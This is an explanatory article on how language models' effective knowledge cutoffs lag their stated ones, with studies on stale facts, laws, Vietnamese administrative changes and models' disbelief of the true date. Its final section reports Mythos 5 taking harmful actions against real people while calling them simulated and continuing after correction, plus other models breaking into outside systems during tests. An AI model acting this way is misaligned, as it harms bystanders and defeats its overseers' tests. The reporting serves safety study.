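The verb tenses a model uses fit a date close to its announced cutoff, but the facts it gives are often years older. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) defined a model's *effective cutoff* separately for each source of text, as the date to which its knowledge of that source actually corresponds. For Wikipedia, this is the date of the version that the model matches most closely.

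To find each model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, the researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured the model's *perplexity* on every version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so familiar text has low perplexity. If a model has its lowest perplexity on the March 2020 version of the article on Liverpool, its knowledge of Liverpool corresponds to that month. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average perplexity over all the articles.

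For models trained on the Pile, an open collection of text, the method gave March 2020, which matches the date of its Wikipedia copy. For those trained on RedPajama, the method gave 2019, even though the developers had included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

This happens partly because new crawls contain old pages. Most developers use Common Crawl, an archive that repeatedly copies large parts of the web. A crawl made in 2023 collects pages as they stand that year, and many haven't changed since 2015. Some are copies of old Wikipedia articles that other sites never updated. Falcon's web collection excludes Wikipedia's own site, yet the resulting model still best matched the version of Wikipedia from around January 2020. Developers also reuse old collections. RedPajama, LLaMA and the first OLMo all contain C4, a cleaned crawl from April 2019, and their effective cutoffs are skewed towards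 that date.

The other cause is imperfect *deduplication*, the removal of repeated text before training. The software finds identical copies but can miss those that differ slightly or are reworded. Suppose the data contains one copy of the Liverpool article from 2023 and six from 2018 to 2020 that differ from each other by a few sentences. If all seven remain, the model trains on the older account six times as often as on the new one.

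The table shows how much the dates differ within each model. The figures come from van Adrichem and colleagues, who took some of the Wikipedia dates from Cheng and colleagues and calculated the others by the same method.

| Model | Training data ends | Best match with Wikipedia | Associative year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2020 |
| Falcon-RW, 7 billion | early 2023 | January 2020 | 2021 |
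| RedPajama, 7 billion | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |

The Stanford team treated the Wikipedia dates as predictions of the training cutoff and found an average error of 2.71 years, compared with 0.85 years for the verbs. The comparison is a little unfair because the older method estimates something else. For OLMo 2, the year 2024 is a good estimate of when the training data ends, while September 2018 is a better guide to the facts the model is likely to get wrong. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a model for tax advice when its announced cutoff is 2023 but its knowledge of the tax code dates from 2022.

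The gap can also occur in recent commercial models. Anthropic gives May 2026 as the cutoff of Claude Opus 5. In Shankar's quiz on dated news events, the model's answers seemed to show no more knowledge than those of earlier Claude models with a January 2026 cutoff. Questions about software package versions gave the same result. Shankar describes all these dates as estimates, because outsiders have little to check them against.

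### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers have trained models on text from a known period to check what a cutoff does. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built twelve models with 1.3 billion weights each, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. They were interested in finance, where a present-day model that "predicts" the 2008 crash from 2007 news may be repeating what it learned about 2008.

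The team sorted web pages by crawl date, which gives only the latest date a page could have been written. A page crawled in 2015 may date from the 1990s, so the 2015 model's knowledge can be older than its label. The example answers usually used in post-training come from present-day people and models, so the team instead had a modern model turn pages from each year into questions and answers, and accepted only words found on the page, plus ordinary connecting words.

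The cutoffs held, with each model's perplexity changing direction at its own cutoff year, as it should when later text is unfamiliar. However, nothing indicated that the models could identify where their knowledge ended. When asked about Claude Code, a product from February 2025, the 2024 model made up an answer. General ability hardly depended on the cutoff. The 2013 model averaged 39.4 on tests of science, common sense and similar skills, and the 2024 model averaged 41.8, so a good score on such tests is little indication of whether a model is up to date.

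Yan and colleagues also measured the opposite error, in which a model has been trained on information from after the date it is supposed to assume. They had models rate 61,290 stock-market headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the company. When each year's headlines were rated by the previous year's model, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated the same headlines, the figure was 0.330. A bank that tested a trading strategy on past headlines with the 2024 model would therefore overestimate the strategy's profits.

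In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. They measured how well it predicted short descriptions of 2,344 historical events up to 2025. The descriptions became harder for the model to predict at around 1913 and stayed harder. For Llama 3.1, which has training data up to 2023, the difficulty was about the same for every period.

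TypewriterLM still gave answers about later events, including the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The team traced both to the library catalogue, whose date field holds the year of printing for a book but can hold the year the series began for a journal. A volume from the 1960s could therefore pass the filter if its journal had started before 1914. An ordinary date bug in the software that prepared the data thus became a false assumption about the present in the model's weights, and editing the date field can't correct it there.

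Such leaks were rare, at well under 1% of later events, but the test can't show much because TypewriterLM correctly identified and dated only 6.2% of the events from *before* its cutoff. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a stronger model of this kind, Talkie, which was trained on English from before 1931. Talkie scored 34.5% on the same test. It can also name the US president of 1936, which should not be possible from its training text.

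The period a model's training text comes from shapes its language as well as its knowledge. In one test, a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Luo and colleagues had the scenes rewritten in old-fashioned prose, with cookies becoming biscuits baked at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

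The effect also appears in Polish. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918. For the largest model, words from after 1918 were much harder to predict than words of the period, by about 3.1 bits per byte of text. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap. Kocur's models also kept to spellings that Polish later dropped, such as "komisya" for "komisja".

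Modern models have the reverse bias. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for representing the past, reports that they can score below chance when picking the authentic missing passage from an old text, because they rate a modern-sounding one as more probable. A strong model can largely overcome this when it writes the answer itself. On the benchmark's measure of date error, Kimi K3 was off by 6.6 years on average, and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B by 105.2.

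### What a model knows about itself

Training also gives a model an outdated picture of itself. The model doesn't exist yet when a developer collects the training text, so the passages about AI describe earlier models.

In *LLMs don’t know who they are*, Variengien (2026) gave the latest Claude and OpenAI models no system prompt and asked which model they were. They could identify their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version or tier (Anthropic's tiers include the smaller Haiku and the larger Sonnet and Opus). Users of the chat products rarely notice this because the system prompt there gives the model's name.

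The models also estimated their own ability poorly. Variengien asked them to estimate their scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates. Fable's real score is 174, which was a record when Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported it in *The Epoch Brief* in November. Recent models generally gave estimates that were too low, as one would expect if the estimates came from text about older models.

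Variengien then let the models search the web and write code to test themselves. Their estimates barely changed, and most of the change came when a model worked out its own training cutoff and concluded that it must be a later model. Variengien presents these as quick experiments, and suggests that the models' picture of themselves comes more from what others wrote about earlier systems than from the millions of hard tasks they solved in training.

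A model can soundly infer only the earliest possible current date from its training cutoff. If Fable 5.2 worked out that its data runs to June 2026, it could rule out being a model from 2025, but not tell whether the conversation was happening in its first week of service or a year later.

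## Office holders, prices and laws that change after training

Even a model that has the right date can't tell from it which of its facts have expired. For a large group of similar facts, however, a simple formula gives a rough idea of how many have. Suppose that facts of one kind change at a constant rate of *r* per year. After *t* years, the share that has expired is

1 − e^(−rt)

where e is about 2.718. The formula is only an illustration. If people hold an office for four years on average, *r* is 1/4. When a model's knowledge is 18 months old, *rt* is 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, and about 31% of the office holders it names are wrong. Dividing 1.5 by 4 would give 37.5%, which is too high, because some posts change hands twice and the old name can become wrong only once.

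At this rate, GPT-6 Astra would have had 8% of such names wrong when OpenAI released it, and would have 28% wrong by the earliest date Amazon may withdraw it. GPT-4o's data will be 38 months old when OpenAI shuts it down, and the model would have 55% of the names wrong by then.

The rate *r* differs for other kinds of fact. *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?* (2022), a study of large databases of facts, predicts that birthplaces and facts about dead people will hardly ever change, so their *r* is close to zero. The study gives Elon Musk's place of residence as an example of an answer that should carry a warning.

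The formula also assumes that every fact was current at the model's cutoff. But many of the answers that van Adrichem and colleagues got from OLMo 2 were already out of date by then, so *t* differs between facts even within one model.

Changes often come together, but the formula assumes they come one at a time. For example, all tax rates set for a single calendar year expire on 31 December. A model trained on data up to April 2026 could have every 2026 rate right until that day, but the next day it would be right only about those that parliament renewed unchanged. An average rate of change doesn't help here, but anyone can look up the failure date in advance, as with a date rollover bug.

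### Office holders

A model that names a former office holder may never have learned the new name, or it may have learned both and given the old one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tried to separate the two cases. From Wikidata, a public database, they took 8,746 changes of head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson or head coach between 2010 and 2024. They asked four base models, the largest with 8 billion weights, who holds each post, without specifying a date, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the old and new names.

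In all four models, the old name was more probable for 53% to 54% of the changes, which is slightly worse than random guessing. Some of the "new" holders may also have left since, because a post can have several holders in fourteen years.

The team then put a date from the new holder's term into each question. If this gave the new name a reasonable probability, they concluded that the model had learned it. The smallest model, a version of Qwen 2.5, passed this test for 28% of the changes, and Llama 3.1 8B for 66%. Of the changes each model had learned by this test, only 4% to 10% were ones where it preferred the old name without a date but the new name when the question included one. By this measure, missing knowledge was a bigger problem than a preference for old names.

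The preference was strongest for heads of state, at 7% to 24%. In the three larger models, it was most common for changes made in 2020 and 2021. Perhaps the new holders had taken office early enough for the models to learn their names, but too late for much to have been written about them.

Putting a date before the question produced the new name in 61% to 81% of these conflicting cases. This range probably overstates how much a date helps in general, because the team chose the cases partly for the fact that a dated question worked.

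The researchers also copied the activations of one upper layer from the dated question into the undated one, which flipped the answer in 72% to 85% of cases. But a detector they trained on the activations did little better than chance at predicting which questions were affected.

*Time Present and Time Past* (2026) describes the results of evolveQA, a test that Nakshatri and colleagues built from dated notices by Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and the World Health Organization. Models' accuracy was 6% to 31% lower on facts that had changed. They often gave an outdated answer in their own words even though they picked the current one from a list. Chat users don't usually supply a list of answers, so a multiple-choice test can make a model seem more up to date than it is in ordinary use.

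### Prices

The error in an outdated price can grow over time, unlike the error of naming a former office holder as the current one. If prices rise by 9.2% in a year, a model that repeats last year's price gives a figure 8.4% too low (1 − 1/1.092).

Inflation surged in Britain after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2025) used this period to test a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data ended in September 2021, before the surge. The researchers, who work at the Bank of England, had the model answer as people in the Bank's household survey. In each prompt, they described a person's age, income, region and other details, and asked how much prices had changed over the past 12 months.

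When the prompt contained no price data, the answers averaged 2.7% or 3.2%, depending on the temperature setting. Official inflation in February 2023, the month of the survey, was 9.2%. The answers were much closer to the 2.6% average from 1989 to the model's cutoff, as if inflation were still normal. The researchers' sample prompt gives no date, so nothing in it indicated that inflation was unusually high.

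Recent data largely corrected the error. When the prompt added that food prices had risen by 17% and energy prices by 88%, along with figures for restaurants and other goods, the model's average rose to 9.4% or 10.8%, compared with 8.6% for the real households. However, the data also affected the model's answers about inflation in five years' time. It gave about 5.4%, while the households expected 3.9%.

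Later OpenAI models had a different problem. Without price data, the inflation they reported for the same survey rose by about three percentage points for each year between their release dates. Some of these models shared a stated cutoff of September 2021, and Anesti and colleagues suspect that post-training on human feedback had added newer information. British inflation fell quickly after its peak, so a model that had learned about the surge could overestimate inflation afterwards.

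The study measures beliefs about inflation rates, so it is only indirect evidence of the price a model would give for a loaf of bread or a month's rent. Numbers may be especially hard to update. *Carpe Diem* (2023) reports that language models whose training continued on newer versions of Wikipedia often kept outdated facts and had particular difficulty replacing numbers and dates.

### Numbers in Norwegian law

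Laws provide more direct evidence about outdated numbers, because official records show each value and when it applied. Nicolaysen (2026) used such records in *norregel* to write 916 questions about Norwegian rules, such as tax rates, age limits and amounts in kroner. Each question was about the value in force on a stated date.

The scoring program compared each answer with the history of the rule. An answer was *correct* if it matched the value on the given date, *outdated* if it matched an earlier value, and *wrong* if it was any other number. Refusals and other answers from which the program couldn't read exactly one number were *uninterpretable*. Nicolaysen excluded faulty and ambiguous questions, leaving 880. The table gives the results for four models, none of which could search the web. The Opus 5.5 figures come from the first of two runs and the others from the second.

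| Model | Correct | Outdated | Wrong | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 6.5% | 46.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.9% | 11.2% | 44.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.1% | 8.8% | 37.3% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 11.7% | 5.5% | 81.6% | 1.2% |

Opus 5.5 gave a wrong number about seven times as often as an outdated one. Of its 408 wrong numbers, 359 appear nowhere in the recorded histories, though some may be values from before the records begin. In 234 questions, an earlier value matched the correct one, so an outdated answer there would count as correct. Even so, checking only for old figures would probably miss most of the model's errors.

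Opus 5.5's outdated answers had a median age of one year. The model got 71% of percentages right but only 33% of amounts in kroner. Amounts may be harder because many change every year, so a model can more easily confuse similar figures from different years.

In the second run, Nicolaysen tested whether outdated answers are more common for rules that took effect after a model's cutoff, and published the analysis plan before running the models. Among readable answers from five models, the outdated share was 17.8 percentage points higher for these rules than for earlier ones (95% confidence interval 7.7 to 28.9).

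The newer rules' longer histories could also explain this difference. These rules had about 8 to 10 different earlier values on average, compared with about 6 for the rest, and a model that guesses is more likely to hit an old value when there are more of them. Nicolaysen had planned a check for this, which counts an answer as outdated only if it matches the most recent value that differs from the correct one. Under this check, the difference fell to 3.9 points, with an interval from −3.6 to 12.7, so the true difference could be zero. The other planned checks all supported the original result, but none removed the effect of the longer histories, and Nicolaysen does not consider the result robust.

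The stricter rule also discards some answers that really are outdated. Only 56% of all outdated answers matched the most recent different value, so the rule alone might have cut the difference from 17.8 points to about 10 (17.8 × 0.56). The difference fell further, which suggests that lucky guesses account for part of the original figure. The size of that part is hard to estimate from only 115 readable answers about rules from after the cutoff.

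Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which have the same stated cutoff of August 2025, also differed in how often they gave a readable number. Of the 36 questions in this test about rules that took effect after that date, Opus 4.5 gave no readable number for 30, and Opus 4.6 for one. If most of the unreadable answers were refusals, Opus 4.5 users could often see where its knowledge ended, while Opus 4.6 users almost always got a number.

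### Old and new law in German cases

Some legal questions require the new version of a rule and others the old one, so a model can err by applying either version where the other is required. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested for both errors with 312 questions about German statutes. A Gemini model drafted 697 candidate questions from dated versions of six statutes, and two senior law students and a lawyer selected the sound ones.

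In 115 of the questions, the right answer depends on a change made after the tested models' cutoffs. For example, a landlord gives a tenant notice in February 2025, and the tenant objects by email. Before 1 January 2025, an objection had to be in writing with a signature, but since then an email has been enough. A model that applies the old rule will tell the tenant that the objection is invalid.

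In the other 197 questions, the right answer depends on a rule that parliament has since changed. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from an apparently drunk driver on 3 March 2017 without asking a judge, although one is available. That was unlawful at the time. Since 24 August 2017, the police have been allowed to order such samples themselves, so a model that applies the new rule to the March order will wrongly call it lawful. To answer 84 of these questions, a model has to combine several provisions, some of which may have changed while others have not.

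The table shows what percentage of answers got full marks without retrieval. Another model judged the answers, and its scores agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample.

| Type of question | Model | Right conclusion | Right version of the law | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law changed after the cutoff (115) | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 14% | 0 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 5% | 22 |
| Older law applies, one provision (113) | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 35% | 1 |
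| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 15% | 25 |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 12% | 19 |
| Older law applies, several provisions (84) | ChatGPT-5.2 | 43% | 18% | 3 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 10% | 11 |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 27% | 10% | 14 |

ChatGPT-5.1's score of 40% is poor, because many of the questions have only two possible conclusions, such as lawful or unlawful, and guessing would get about half of those right. Neither model tested on changes after its cutoff got full marks for legal reasoning on any question, and ChatGPT-5.1 never refused to answer.

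The refusals are hard to interpret because the prompt instructed the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to refuse if the information was insufficient, but this part of the experiment provided no texts. A model that refused was following its instructions, so the scores for Claude and DeepSeek may understate how well they could have answered.

The low scores on older cases also don't prove a bias towards newer law, since the models may never have learned the old rule. Prior and colleagues looked for such a bias by comparing cases from before and after October 2014. Without retrieval, the models did slightly better on the later cases, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers call their evidence for the bias mixed.

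Giving a model today's date would not solve the blood sample case. A lawyer who asks about it in 2026 needs the law of March 2017, which is why Prior and colleagues recommend retrieving only the versions of the law in force on the date of the facts. Training on newer law could stop a model from applying old law to new facts but lead it to apply new law to old facts. Windowing had a similar trade-off between future dates and old birth years.

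Models can also identify the right statute but not the right version of it. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the name of a Chinese law and a date, and asked which version was in force. The best result was 61%. In 85% of the errors, on average, the model gave the right law with a wrong or missing version label.

Calculating with dates was much easier. In another part of the test, GPT-5.4 correctly counted the days between two events in a court case 98% of the time. A program with a date rollover bug fails at this sort of calculation.

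GPT-5.4 was also better at recognising a version than at naming it. When it could write out intermediate steps before answering, it correctly judged whether a given version was in force 91% of the time, but named the right version only 59% of the time. Yes-or-no questions are easier to guess, but the gap resembles the one between multiple-choice and free-text questions in evolveQA.

### Vietnam's new map

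Vietnam's administrative reorganization on 1 July 2025 is the closest of these cases to a rollover. The country merged 52 of its 63 provinces into 23 new ones, leaving 34. It also abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards, the smallest units, with 3,321. Every address in the country lost its district, and most got a new ward name. The National Assembly adopted the new provinces on 12 June, so the date on which thousands of facts would become outdated was public in advance.

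In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) used the official tables to write 7,995 questions about the reform, including some about places it did not change. Seven small models that had not learned of the reform correctly answered 73% to 91% of the questions about unchanged wards in unchanged provinces, but at most 1% of those about changed wards in merged provinces. In the second group, 88% to 95% of their answers would have been correct on 30 June.

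The small models answered 71% to 98% of questions correctly when given a passage written after the reform. But when they also got an old passage, 14% to 30% of their answers were outdated.

Phan and Nguyen asked 67 models which province old addresses are in. They counted a model as knowing about the reform if it gave the new province for at least half of the addresses when the question mentioned the reform. Twenty models met this criterion.

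When the researchers then left out the mention of the reform, fourteen of the twenty models gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the addresses. GPT-5.5 gave only the old province every time, although it apparently had access to the current date. When the question began with "as of" and a recent month, six of the twenty models gave the new province for every address. These models had learned the new map from newer training text, but most of them still used the old one by default.

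Once an engineer replaces a faulty date routine, the old code no longer runs, but a model trained on newer text can still answer from the older text.

Old addresses are a slightly unfair test because they include a district that no longer exists, so a reader could reasonably think the question is about the old map. Phan and Nguyen therefore also asked about wards by their new names, without a district. When a ward's new name had also existed before the reform, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province 82% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave only the old province at most 1% of the time, so their errors seem to depend mainly on how the question is worded.

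The newest models are also better with old addresses. Of 13 Claude models, the four oldest did not know about the reform. The other nine did, but without a hint, only Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered with just the new province about half the time.

Stating today's date in the system prompt helped less than putting a date in the question. In a test with 80 wards, twelve models had the date in the system prompt and could not reason before answering. Ten of them still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the wards. When models could reason and the question began with "as of" and the date, seven of eight never gave the old province alone. Perhaps a model treats a date in the system prompt as background and one in the question as part of what it has to answer.

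Offering a tool that returns the date did not help either. Without reasoning, five of six models never used it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, used it for 29% of the questions but still gave the old province each time.

A hidden date can also make a model appear more up to date. Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B gave only the new province for 55% of old addresses, but the template that formats its conversations automatically adds the current date. When the researchers removed the date, the figure fell to 9%.

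Models that got the main facts of the reform right often got the details wrong. GPT-6 named the right successor for all 29 provinces that had merged into one with a different name. For renamed wards, it gave the right new name only 40% of the time, even when the question mentioned the reform. Opus 5.5 scored 65%, while several other models that got the main facts right scored at most 4%. Correcting a wrong date in a program also corrects everything the program later calculates from it, but a language model seems to need separate evidence for many of the consequences of a change.

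Including a date in the question can also introduce errors. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 began to assign some wards to a neighbouring province even though the wards' own province had kept its name. Their accuracy on such wards fell by 18 to 21 percentage points. Similarly, the bug in GPSD would have "corrected" a week number that was already right.

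## Models that refuse to believe the true date

In the Vietnamese test, most models that had today's date in the system prompt still answered from the old map. Other models reject a true date when they are given one. *Date disbelief* is a model's refusal to accept a true current date, or its treatment of documents bearing that date as fiction, forgery or a test. The term describes what a model writes and does, whether or not it has any inner conviction.

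### Gemini 3 in November 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The day before, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and cofounder of OpenAI, tried the model, at first without an internet connection, and told it that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model, whose training data ended in 2024, rejected the date and accused Karpathy of trickery. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* adds that the model dismissed repeated attempts to prove the date. After a Google search, it accepted the date, expressed astonishment and apologised.

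Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) called the episode light-hearted, and mentioned other users who had failed to correct language models on facts such as who a country's leader was. But the mistake is strange, because a finished model whose data runs to the end of 2024 can hardly be in use before 2025. Its own training data therefore ruled out 2024, the year it kept giving as the current one.

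The missing search tool doesn't fully explain the problem, because Gemini 3 also didn't accept a date given in its system prompt. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post published two days after the release, describes what happened when the writer of a newsletter about AI asked the model to edit some non-fiction. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. In the reasoning summary that Google shows users, the model treated the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". It also treated GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, as an invention. In another chat, its reasoning included the claim that Gemini 3 didn't exist.

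The model edited the text anyway, so someone who read only the result might never have noticed the disbelief. The harm is easier to see in a complaint on Google's developer forum, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*. A coding agent offered to add references to a website's statements about a war, and every link it supplied was dead. The model's later explanation, that it had taken 2026 to be in the future, is weak evidence because models also invent links when no date is involved. However, Google's ordinary chat app gave the same user several current links.

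Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had this problem before Gemini 3. In an earlier forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reported that the model gave the right date in the chat app but kept giving the date as May 2024 in AI Studio, Google's tool for developers. Another user attributed the difference to the app's extra tools, such as search.

### How a late date becomes evidence of forgery

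A model that expects a date near its training cutoff and meets a later one has two explanations available. Either time has passed since training, or somebody invented the date. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing evidence, gives the odds that time has passed:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if time has passed) / P(evidence if invented)

Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that it is really 2025, and the user pastes in a news article from that November. If such an article is three times as likely in a real 2025 as in a hoax, the odds rise to 3 to 99. Five such independent articles would raise them to 243 to 99, a probability of about 71%, and the model should then accept the date.

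The articles are independent evidence only if different people wrote them. A hoaxer who can forge one article can forge five, so a hoax would explain the other four as well, and they hardly change the odds. If the model assumes a forger skilled enough to make articles that look exactly like real ones, the fraction in the formula equals 1 and adding articles makes no difference. If the model treats rich, consistent detail as a sign of careful forgery, the fraction falls below 1, and each additional article makes the true date seem less likely and the user seem more suspicious.

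Gemini's replies to Karpathy fit the pattern, but nobody has shown that its weights carry out such a calculation. A model that disbelieves the date treats independent sources as if one forger had produced them all. Telstra's network did the opposite when it treated clocks that were copying one another as independent sources.

The main error is in the starting odds. If a model is trained on text written before 2025, November 2025 appears in that text only in forecasts, fiction and misprints, because nobody could yet report on that month. Training also tends to place both the year a model states and the year implied by its verb tenses near the cutoff. But every real conversation takes place after the cutoff. A model that started with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a later date would need very little evidence to accept the true one.

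Splunk's software also rejected a true date, but it did so every time until a corrected file fixed the problem. A model may reject the date in one conversation and accept it in the next. When it rejects the date, it also infers that somebody is deceiving it, which affects how it interprets the next document.

### The role of post-training

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), by an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed evidence about where date disbelief comes from. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is the part of post-training that uses example answers. The team gave models 800 prompts, each asking for a summary of a document dated 2026. Another model checked whether the reasoning or the answer expressed doubt that the year was 2026.

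Gemini 3 Flash already expressed such doubts after Google's supervised fine-tuning, before any later stage of training. Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, did not express them after its own fine-tuning. To find out what caused the difference, the team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of Olmo's questions, varying only which model wrote the answers. The doubts remained when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, but largely disappeared with Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and with answers from Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

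The pre-training and the questions were the same each time, so the answers must have caused the difference. In random mixtures of answers, the doubts increased smoothly with the share written by Gemini.

The team then looked at the 734 questions for which Gemini's answer or Olmo's mentioned a date, about 7% of the total.

| Answers to the 734 questions | Answers to the other 9,266 | Did the model doubt the date? |
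|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None (questions removed) | Gemini's | Yes, almost as much as before |

In the last row, deleting the 734 questions hardly helped, which is surprising because Gemini's answers to them were enough to cause the doubts and replacing those answers with Olmo's was enough to prevent them. Olmo's answers gave the model examples of treating dates normally. Without any such examples, the model apparently based its response to a 2026 document on the remaining Gemini answers. The researchers suggest that doubting the date may fit the general character those answers convey, or that milder traces of doubt got past the filter, but they can't tell which.

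Van Adrichem and colleagues removed every example containing a year, but their model likewise still settled on one. In both experiments, the model drew on other sources once the obvious examples were gone.

The Google DeepMind results are preliminary and cover one base model and one kind of task. They show that a Gemini model can pass date disbelief on to another through its answers, but not how the first model acquired it. An earlier post from the same team, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, helps explain why the trait lasted until release. On most of the safety-related behaviours the team tested, finished Gemini models closely resembled versions that had been through only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. Later training therefore seems to change these behaviours very little, at least in Gemini.

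The team presents date disbelief as a trait that Gemini has and other models lack, but a reader who commented on Google DeepMind's post disagreed. The reader quickly compared two of Google's open Gemma models with Qwen3.5-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and reported that the Gemma models showed date disbelief "but not much more than Qwen". The comment gives no figures, so it is better evidence that other model families have the trait than of how common it is in them. The trait may differ even between one company's models, since Alibaba also made QwQ-32B, which wrote some of the Olmo answers that did not pass the trait on.

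Meta's Llama models can also perform worse when given a date, though the dates in this case were false. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) searched for the dates that would most change a model's output when placed in its system prompt. A date in the year 3846 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a set of multiple-choice questions from 70.8% to 34.3%, though the answers did not depend on the date. The researchers attribute the Llama models' losses mostly to refusals that the date triggered. None of the dates they scored from 2024 to 2026 caused a statistically significant loss in either Llama model.

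### Mythos 5 and the year 2026

A model can also use a date as a reason to treat real people as simulated. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model took harmful actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Its reasoning described them as part of a simulation.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the situation without internet access and asked several models whether one of these people was real. The answers contained 15 types of argument that the researchers judged clearly invalid. All 15 supported the conclusion that the person was simulated.

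Two of the 15 involve dates. Number 11, which appeared in 12% of responses, is that the system clock or a security certificate gave the year as 2026. In one example, Mythos 5 called such timestamps "future-dated" and concluded that the whole environment was artificial. The argument fails because Mythos 5 came into use in June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from the same month, has training data up to January 2026. If the data for Mythos 5 ends at about the same time, 2026 should not even have looked like a future year.

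Number 14, at about 1%, is that independent sources agreed on the date. Mythos 5 had seen timestamps from mid-2026 on several websites and took their agreement as a sign of a high-quality imitation of the internet. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that a lack of inconsistencies is evidence against a simulation. In this rare case, the fraction in Bayes' rule fell below 1, so better evidence for the true date counted against that date.

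Other arguments were far more common. For instance, 90% of responses cited a file suggesting that the person used an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers do.

Nothing in the study suggests that dates caused the behaviour. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to Mythos 5's notes, for example that the person was real and unconnected with the test. With more clarifications, the model more often acknowledged, when asked, that its actions would harm a real person, but even with all 16 it continued in every run. Correcting its beliefs about the date would therefore probably not have stopped it either.

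The researchers' explanation is "motivated reasoning", in which a model favours whatever conclusion lets it continue its task. On this account, the date was just another argument the model could use for continuing. They call their evidence about the underlying cause indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which its models broke into outside systems during tests. The prompts had said that the models had no internet access, so it was natural for them to assume at first that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. An internal research model wondered whether the date was really June 2026 or the test was running in a "future-dated" sealed copy of the world. When investigators replayed part of the Mythos 5 incident and asked how likely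 its target was to be real, the model put the chance at 5%. It cited a simulated clock, but here too the date was only one of several reasons.

### When the suspicion is right

Models are often run in artificial settings. In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios in which another model wrote the output of every tool. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

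However, a test doesn't necessarily use a false date. Testers sometimes invent a future date, but they can just as well use the real one. Google DeepMind's 800 summaries were a test that the team ran in 2026, so a model would have been right to suspect a test but wrong to conclude that it wasn't 2026.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is more likely to be correct when tests are common. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that a model said it was in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal use. Suppose a model suspects a simulation in 89% of tests and 0.76% of real tasks. (The two figures come from different models and measure slightly different things.) About 93% of its suspicions would be correct if one task in ten were a test, but only about 10% would be if one in a thousand were.

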